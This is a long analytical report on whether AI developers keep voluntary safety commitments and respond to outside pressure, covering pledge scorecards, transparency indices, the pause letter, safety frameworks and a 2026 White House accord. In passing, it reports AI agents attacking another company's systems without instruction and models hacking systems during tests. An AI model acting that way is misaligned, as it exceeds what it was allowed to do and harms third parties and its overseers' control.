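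One researcher coded every case from news reports, official statements, regulators' findings and court papers, and two others each coded half as a check. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these by finding more sources and discussing them. The complaints concerned single wrong answers, the design of a system, the setting in which it was used, the institution's own practices, and the buildings that house the computers. Harmed individuals, public-interest groups, workers and regulators often pressed the same complaint. At least two of these four took part in 37 of the 43 disputes, so it is hard to credit any one of them.

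Institutions usually resisted, in six ways:

| Response | Example | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | A tribunal made the airline compensate the customer |
| Denying or playing down harm | A US eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | The charity shut the chatbot down |
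| Restricting who can complain | The facial-recognition company Clearview AI said that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York firm | A court rejected the argument |
| Defending the system | The UK prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | The government dropped it within days |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho called its formula for disabled people's care budgets a trade secret | A settlement required a new formula, still incomplete in 2026 |
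| Conceding a little, or late | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers | The monitoring continued during the appeal |

Several of these defences failed in the end, but while they lasted the challengers bore the cost of proving what had happened.

Pi and colleagues link success to five factors. First, the harm is well documented and people can trace it to somebody's decision. Second, the challengers form a visible coalition. Third, institutions weigh what they would lose by giving way, and they move faster when they have an alternative ready. Fourth, somebody must be able to enforce the result. Fifth, it matters how challengers define the problem. A complaint about one incident tends to get a remedy for one person, so challengers who want wider change usually have to show a pattern.

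The factors matter at different times. In Idaho, where the dispute began in 2012, the plaintiffs could not examine the formula, so they argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their care. That won them the settlement in 2017. After that, enforcement mattered most, and in 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays. Change came much faster at Stanford's hospital, where the conditions coincided. Junior doctors protested after an algorithm passed them over for Covid vaccines, and the hospital dropped it within days. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and people could allocate the vaccines instead.

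Pi and colleagues also say that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. This claim goes further than their evidence, because they derived the factors from the same 43 cases the factors are meant to explain and have not yet tested them on new ones.

Readers also can't calculate a success rate from the study, because Pi and colleagues looked for variety and relied on cases that had left a public record. Sixteen of the 43 disputes ended at least partly with the institution abandoning the system, but such endings are probably over-represented because one of the sources was research on decisions to discontinue algorithms. The figures on speed also need care. The study lists 13 disputes as resolved in the year they began, but three of those had no outcome beyond a symbolic one, including the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause the training of their largest models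 for six months.

### How much carries over to frontier developers?

Few of the 43 disputes concern frontier models. More than a third are against public bodies such as benefits agencies, police forces and schools. Four clearly challenge how a frontier developer builds its general-purpose models: the pause letter, a 2025 hunger strike aimed at Anthropic, a lawsuit over OpenAI's use of personal data, and a lawsuit over Anthropic's use of pirated books.

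Two of the four campaigns targeted Anthropic, with very different results. The hunger striker wanted the company to stop work on human-level AI until safety rules were in place, and after 30 days there was no report that it had talked to him. The authors who sued won a settlement the same year, in which Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, destroy its datasets of pirated books and certify that it had done so. A judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, and the terms that Pi and colleagues list do not include withdrawing any model. The authors had a legal claim and a demand the company could meet while staying in business, and the hunger striker had neither. Because the demands were so different, the comparison cannot show how much the law contributed by itself.

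The finding about unchecked promises seems likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to the chemical industry. A developer that grades its own safety work can also look better than it is. Secrecy makes the problem worse. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required thousands of plants to publish their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable data series exists for dangerous capabilities or near misses at AI companies. Labour campaigners could interview workers outside factories, but outsiders cannot learn much about an unreleased model unless the company or one of its employees lets them.

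The small number of leading AI developers could make it easier or harder for them to police each other. The nuclear scheme also covered few companies, which makes it easier for peers to watch each other. But regulation had reduced competition between those companies, whereas AI developers race each other to release. The public can probably tell the leading AI developers apart better than it could chemical companies, which would make it harder for a careless developer to hide behind a shared pledge, but would also give each developer less reason to police the others.

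Capital matters mainly because it raises the cost of giving way. A developer that has spent billions on data centres can change an age limit or delete a dataset far more easily than it can stop training larger models. The operators of São Paulo's metro argued that abandoning their facial-recognition system would cost more than keeping it, and they had much less at stake than a frontier developer. The wage gains in Indonesia are a poor guide to such costly concessions, because higher pay left the brands' business intact.

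The effect of the lack of victims is harder to judge. Pi and colleagues found that campaigns stalled when the harm still lay in the future and the demand threatened the institution's core interests. The threat to core interests may matter more than the timing of the harm. Apple announced in 2021 that it would scan users' photos for images of child abuse, paused the plan a month later after privacy groups objected, and eventually cancelled it without having scanned anyone's photos. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019 as a precaution, although voters later loosened the city's controls on police surveillance. Google's staff got the company to give up Project Maven, a military contract, and residents of a Missouri town stopped a data centre before it was built. In each case the target could give up one product, contract or site and carry on with the rest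 of its work.

For campaigns about future harm, Pi and colleagues recommend starting with evidence and procedural safeguards rather than immediately demanding withdrawal. Some of their methods suit governments better than companies. Freedom-of-information requests cover public records, and the fair-procedure argument that worked in Idaho relied on a state agency's duty to give people due process. By default, a private developer owes the public neither access to its records nor due process. Campaigners would have to secure equivalent rights by statute or, as the unions did with the clothing brands, by contract.

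## Do AI developers keep the promises they make in public?

Outsiders who try to check an AI developer's promises rely mostly on what the developer chooses to publish. They have no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions reports. The most careful attempt covers eight commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July of that year. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. These were voluntary public promises, which no court can enforce as such. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. They also promised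 to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They asked, for example, whether a company brings in outsiders to attack its models and whether it has a programme to catch insider threats. A company got a point for each question if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 gave enough evidence for a yes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, so each score depended on what the company chose to publish. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

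OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent, or 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. The average was 54 per cent according to the summary of the published paper, though its results section gives 53.3 and other versions of the summary give 52 or 53. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent for this too, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

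A company that scored zero may still guard its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to disclose anything publicly, and they have good reason to keep their defences secret from thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise about weights was a poor fit for them.

High scores need to be read just as carefully. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them only because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that contradicted it.

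A yes-or-no question also can't show how well a company did something. A company that tests a model for a week and one that tests for three months could both answer yes. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, describes reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. It also repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, after staff had planned the launch party.

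The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0 per cent on average, against 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That seems likely, and it makes the gap weak evidence of what signing achieved. The White House may have started with the companies that were already doing most of what it asked. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, and the study includes none that didn't sign, so it can't separate the effect of the promise from what the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment, partly to help show what difference the promise made.

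### A promise with a deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Their promise to each publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was unusually easy to check. A safety framework is a company's own rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the first version of Google's to 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The Paris summit deadline can't have been the reason these three had a framework. It probably mattered more to Meta, which published its first one about a week before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft ready in time and finished it in August 2025.

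Others have still not kept their promises. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded no published framework at three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It gave the French company Mistral an F for safety frameworks and recommended that it publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, but Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had. Neither signatory has faced a formal penalty, because the commitments included none.

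So the deadline probably did produce some documents. Whether a developer sticks to its framework once that becomes expensive is a harder test.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signatories also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on its capabilities and risks, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", without publishing any account of its safety tests.

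Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model and would publish a model card, a document describing how the developer built and tested it, at the full launch. But TIME later pointed out that Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Fortune (2025) reported that critics complained Google had broken its promises to the US government as well as those it made in Seoul.

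Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model, and included only a short section on safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager", while a Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". On 28 April Google added 17 pages on its evaluations and said that outside testers had taken part, but didn't name them. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google publishes a detailed technical report once for each family of models, after general release. Under that policy, the public can use a preview for months before the detailed report appears.

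On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a breach of trust. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists their three demands:

1. Google should treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it.
2. It should publish safety reports on a set timetable for every future release.
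3. It should name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also told TIME that the testers included the research groups Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had received the model only after its release.

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and the letter of its promise to explain outsiders' part in the testing. The second charge is stronger, because Google avoided Fortune's direct questions about the government testing institute in April and took nearly five months to answer them. The charge of lateness is weaker than it sounds, since the promise to report publicly sets no deadline and a report published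 three weeks after release is still public. The institute's late access to the model was probably the worst part for safety, because testers can't warn against a release after it has happened. Yet under the commitments, companies need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so even this may not be a breach.

Google said that it had complied and that an experimental release was different. It never said that safety reports were unnecessary, so its defence looks a lot like the behaviour of the European governments that could not openly oppose enlargement.

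Other developers had done as badly or worse. xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a safety report for it. OpenAI had also published its report on Deep Research 22 days late, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had focused on Google because the company's AI division is based in London.

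### What Google did at later releases

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a detailed safety report in time for launch coverage such as The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* to refer readers to it. In that report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google says that outside groups tested a similar earlier version using their own methods, and that their findings informed its decision on whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Google mostly calls these groups "third party evaluator(s)", so the parliamentarians still did not get the names.

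Google's documentation for its next release was less impressive. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) appeared in February, and one review, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called it "thin". In July, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's safety documents became very long with Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026 and, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, gave it first to trusted cyber defenders while taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach on 13 October. Google's full account, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to 217 pages and has separate sections on independent outside testing. The blogger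 thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* welcomed the length but found that the report often concentrated on the wrong details, gave scores he couldn't interpret, and changed which older model it compared Argon with so that Argon always won.

The parliamentarians may deserve some credit for Google's prompt report on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out less than three months after their letter. But disclosure was also becoming a legal duty. Google's report refers to its "systemic risk assessment", and systemic risk is a term from the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute also says that five developers, including Google, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing fits either explanation, and both the letter and the law could have contributed.

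### Grading the companies year after year

Two organisations grade developers repeatedly, which should show whether the developers are improving. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers give developers up to 100 points for disclosing details such as training data, computing power and known risks. For the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of experts grades developers from A+ to F.

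| Edition | Companies | Result | Change of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, October 2023 | 10 | Average 37 | First edition |
| Transparency Index, 2024 | 14 | Average 58 | Same questions, but developers submitted reports |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | Average 40 | New questions and stricter marking |
| AI Safety Index, 2024 | 6 | Best grade C | First edition |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | Best grade C+ | Third edition |
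| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 | Best grade C+ | Two questions added |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the Stanford team hoped its first scores, which ran from 12 to 54, would motivate companies to disclose more. Companies seemed to be doing so six months later, when *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* put the same 100 questions to 14 developers. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, although AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI only one. Part of the rise came from better data collection, because the researchers searched for public information themselves in the first round, while developers submitted reports in the second.

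*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that this progress then reversed, with the average falling by 18 points. The fall is hard to interpret because, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, the team added questions, made several others stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Stricter questions or low-scoring new companies can lower the average even if no company has become more secretive. Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, which the new companies can't explain, though the stricter questions might explain some of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on incentives across the industry. If that is right, there isn't yet much of a shared norm for the index to enforce.

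The Future of Life Institute's first grades for AI companies were also low. IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* reported that Anthropic led the 2024 edition with a C, that the other five companies got D+ or lower, and that Meta failed. The two latest editions are the easiest to compare, because 35 of the 37 questions in July 2026 were also in the previous edition. Of the eight companies in both, Meta rose from D to D+, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept the same grades. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades than before, and xAI and DeepSeek now fail. The two new questions, about military use and how companies handle serious incidents, may have lowered some grades.

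The institute is not a neutral examiner, since it organised the 2023 letter asking developers to pause. A company can also earn credit in its index for answering its survey or for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Seven outside reviewers give the grades, which helps, but they choose their own weights, so a small change in a company's grade between editions may reflect the reviewers more than the company. The institute's factual findings are easier to check against documents than the grades are. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

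### Do the grades change practice?

The best evidence that AI developers keep their public promises is the transparency scores of 2024. The researchers thought their index, along with other pressures, was driving improvement. Because the index requires disclosure, a company that discloses more has changed its conduct in that respect. But there was no comparison group of ungraded developers, and a company that becomes more open about its training data may still train and test its models as it did before.

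There is less evidence on safety practice. Meta is the only company whose grade rose in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Only the rewards are a practice rather than a document, and they are fairly cheap. The institute's reviewers also complained that Meta undermined its otherwise reasonable whistleblower policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

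Embarrassment alone seems to have done little to improve existential safety, the area with the worst grades. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the lowest possible marks in this category, which covers a company's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control. Seven months later, all three got an F in it. That is a short time to build a serious safety programme, but the companies could have published a plan for one.

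OpenAI's lead in risk assessment is more encouraging, because that part of the index covers tests a company has carried out rather than what it has promised. The Future of Life Institute attributes the lead to a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testers. The lead doesn't show that OpenAI expanded its testing to get a better grade, and the company's overall grade fell in the same edition.

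## Have outside arguments changed how developers define the problem and bargain over it?

In March 2023, before it started grading AI developers, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and it wanted governments to impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that outside experts audit whether developers followed them.

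No major developer agreed to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance" about where to pause. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, saw no effective way to pause without governments. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year. The argument then was about whether slowing down made sense and whether anyone could make it happen. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both proposing limits of their own.

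### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive echoed its title in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and linked to the letter (Amodei, 2026). He wrote, "We must slow the pace", but added that "pacing does not mean halting" training or technical progress. A company that paces itself takes enough time to make its models safe and lets outsiders confirm that it has done so.

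Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was an argument from a campaign group. He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He had also been alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He still thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. That is a reasonable objection to pausing for research, but a weaker one to the letter's plan for shared rules and audits. That plan didn't require a dangerous model to study, although rules written without one might have been poor.

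By his own account, events persuaded him, but outsiders influenced how he understood those events. His description of the Hugging Face attack links to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and he named METR as the kind of body that should check Anthropic's work. Outsiders' findings may have influenced him more than their demands did.

His plan had three steps. Each developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluator access, which put no limit on how fast it could work. The plan included no figure for how much progress should slow.

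### Who agreed, and with what?

Business Today lists Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis among the essay's supporters. Altman was the most specific. He said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in outside evaluators, the part of the plan that Anthropic had already promised to carry out.

Hassabis's support committed Google to less than it might seem. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he still chaired Google DeepMind but had stopped running Google's AI efforts in August. On 4 December, at the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, he said that some questions about AI "cannot be left to technologists alone". Under the principles, the companies developing and deploying AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and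 three other companies attended, but the principles were not designed to shape regulation.

At the end of September, after signing an agreement with President Trump on safety controls, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step" that the main American developers had accepted audits and reviews. He praised these checks on how developers build their models but did not mention speed in his post. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the same agreement, although he had told Trump that there was too much alarmism about AI and that companies could choose their own pace.

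Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, developers copy each other's safety measures partly to compete for staff. Altman's promise on evaluators fits this account, but both companies also faced public alarm about the same incident, which could explain the promise equally well.

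### Limits with numbers in them

Amodei published Part 2 on 30 November. He again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might develop it first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build AI safely. But he was now much more definite about limits. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model.

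A 14-day wait is short, and Amodei called it experimental, but it is much easier to check than "we must slow the pace", because an evaluator inside the company could compare two dates. Its weak point is the definition of a model that advances the frontier. A company that applies this definition itself can avoid the wait by deciding that its next model doesn't qualify.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay a few hours later. They wrote that AI development must preserve "humanity's control over its own future", and proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such limits would cap a model's capabilities, whereas Anthropic's wait restricts how quickly one model can help build the next. An evolving limit would restrain a developer only if someone else decided when to raise it, and it would require an agreed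 way to measure how much smarter a machine is than a person.

Over three and a half years, the two companies moved from disputing whether to slow down to proposing how to do it and who should verify it. They did not accept the letter's original demand to stop training the most powerful models for a fixed time, but Amodei did accept something close to its fallback, government intervention. His essay outlined a federal law, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), his proposal would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

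### Bargaining over a standards body

While these essays appeared, three developers were negotiating over who would write the rules. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* cites unnamed people who said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay. If so, his call for coordination can't have started the talks, and may have been partly a public bargaining move.

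OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the body's reported name and said the companies were modelling it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The name and design come from press reports, and the authority does not seem to have launched by early December, so it is safest to treat it as a plan.

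The comparison with FINRA makes the proposed authority look stronger than it would be. US law generally requires brokers who deal with the American public to join FINRA, a government commission oversees it, and it can fine its members or bar them from the business. An authority set up by three developers would have none of this unless a statute provided it. It would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, whose members cleaned up no faster than other companies. Business Today reports that Altman told his staff the body would have to form without the US government leading the effort. That was realistic under a president who called warnings about AI a "HOAX", but it would leave the authority without the powers that make FINRA effective.

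The companies also disagreed about antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. Amodei had written that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver.

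Both could be right, because they may have had different agreements in mind. If rivals agree on how to test for biological-weapon risks, they can probably defend that agreement in court. An agreement to train fewer or weaker models is much closer to what the law forbids. A body that needs no waiver would therefore probably set tests but not limit the speed of development. If the companies want to slow down together, they will probably need the waiver, so whether they keep asking for it is a fair measure of how much they want to slow down.

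### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It was one page long and no court could enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. Each signatory made four commitments:

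1. To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and to ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. To give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work.
3. To have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. To put a committee of independent board members in charge of overseeing the work and receiving the reports.

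The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text, so readers can compare it with what campaigners asked for in 2023.

| The 2023 letter | The Accord |
|---|---|
| Pause training above the level of GPT-4 for at least six months | No limit on training or on speed |
| Make the pause public and verifiable | An outside auditor, who reports to the company's own board |
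| Write shared safety rules together with independent experts | The companies meet to establish standards and best practices |
| Have outside experts audit and oversee the shared rules | Outside experts audit each company's own controls |
| Governments impose a moratorium if developers do not act | "It may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" |

The Accord gave campaigners a good part of what they wanted on auditing and nothing on pausing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who resigned in September, had also called for a pause, so the central demand of 2023 had not gone away. The four commitments do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or name the auditor, which the British parliamentarians had asked of Google a year earlier. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single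 method of testing, so each company could pass a different test. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as instructions to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

The Accord covers training as well as release, which matters because several of the recent hacking incidents happened during tests, before any customer had the model. Amodei later wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because the published commitments do not include access like an employee's, and an auditor can assess a company's controls from its documents in two weeks.

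The promises became easier to check on 3 December, when officials met the signatories to agree on the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 minimum internal standards must be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have held a first board committee meeting on compliance. As with the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, companies may set up the required teams and meetings without showing how they will affect launch decisions.

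### Have the developers accepted the argument?

Outside arguments may have changed how developers define the problem and bargain over it. Amodei once dismissed a pause as pointless and now says in public that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. His position on testing has also changed. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes him in 2024 citing the "nascency" of the science of testing as a reason not to write prescriptive laws too early. In November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. Critics can now ask Anthropic why a particular test has not happened, without first having to persuade it that outsiders should test its models. As the European Union's enlargement showed, that can be enough to change what people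 do even if they never change their minds.

Alternatively, the companies may have adopted the language because it was useful to them. Several critics argued this in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), published two days before the Accord, though they had different uses in mind.

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, said the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose who would grade them, rather than asking for more oversight from that centre. He also found it unclear what an "embedded evaluator" would be allowed to investigate. Stosz now works for Transluce, which tests models for these companies, so he knows the problem well and has a stake in how they solve it.

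Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thought the warnings were meant to win over investors before the companies went public and to prepare for political change after the midterm elections. A reputation for safety could also help developers fend off smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from existing harms, and pointed out that AI systems are already used to kill people in war. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and runs an advocacy group, said the companies' talk served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up to act.

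Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Only OpenAI's reply cited conduct. Anthropic's reply is true, but a company can support regulation in general for years while opposing most proposed rules.

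Yew and Judge make the critics' case more carefully. They argue that safety tests can be useful in themselves and still help a company, because the tests direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They do not claim that the tests protect no one or that the companies are insincere. This is a better argument than one about hidden motives because it can be checked against the resulting standards.

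The complaint that companies choose their own overseers fits the Accord well, since the White House's summary says each company hires its auditor. It is less apt for Amodei's November proposal, under which the government would do the testing or license the testers. Shoker's complaint about neglected harms is also mostly right about the Accord, whose four commitments do not mention military use, surveillance or the environmental impact of data centres. They do cover hacking, which the Associated Press had listed among the subjects from which the companies were diverting attention.

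The timing of Part 2 counts against the simplest version of Rolfes's argument, that the warnings were only a sales pitch for the share sale and the midterm elections. The midterms had passed, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November after a sale that raised about $81 billion. Amodei then had little reason to repeat and sharpen the warnings eleven days later, while announcing what Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as calling "costly delays". But he still had reasons of self-interest. Lotz reports that pressure for new restrictions was building as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift, and a company that expects a law has good reason to be the first to publish a draft of it.

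The two readings overlap, because a company can believe what it says and also profit from saying it. But they predict different behaviour, and some of the evidence should arrive early in 2027. Once the auditors are in place, a developer that has accepted the argument for outside checks should be willing to give up the power to dismiss an auditor after an unfavourable report and the power to block its publication, while one that wanted a friendly overseer will keep both.

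Political scientists who study persuasion look for speakers who make the same case to every audience. This gives another test of Anthropic, which must now explain itself to new shareholders as well as to the public and the United Nations. If its executives tell investors that slower training is worth the lost revenue, that would suggest they have really accepted the argument for it, but the essays will look more like public relations if the executives describe the delays as a minor scheduling matter.

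If large developers support regulation to keep out competitors, as Rolfes suggests, they should be lobbying for rules that apply to developers of every size, whereas California's law exempts smaller developers from most of its heavier duties. If Shoker is right, the same companies that welcome audits for biological and cyber risks will resist letting auditors examine their military contracts.

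## Do developers hold back when it costs them?

A promise to hold back is hardest to keep when a valuable model is nearly finished but its safeguards are not. Most large developers have set out in their safety frameworks what they would do in that position. OpenAI and Anthropic both came close to that position in 2026, and both stopped some of their work. Most of the stoppages were short, and outsiders could check very little about them.

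### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as dangerous. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two for each kind of risk, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. One way for it to reach Critical is to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

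OpenAI tests its models against these descriptions and promises not to release one that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards are enough. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, so it decides whether the rules require a delay that it would have to explain to investors. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

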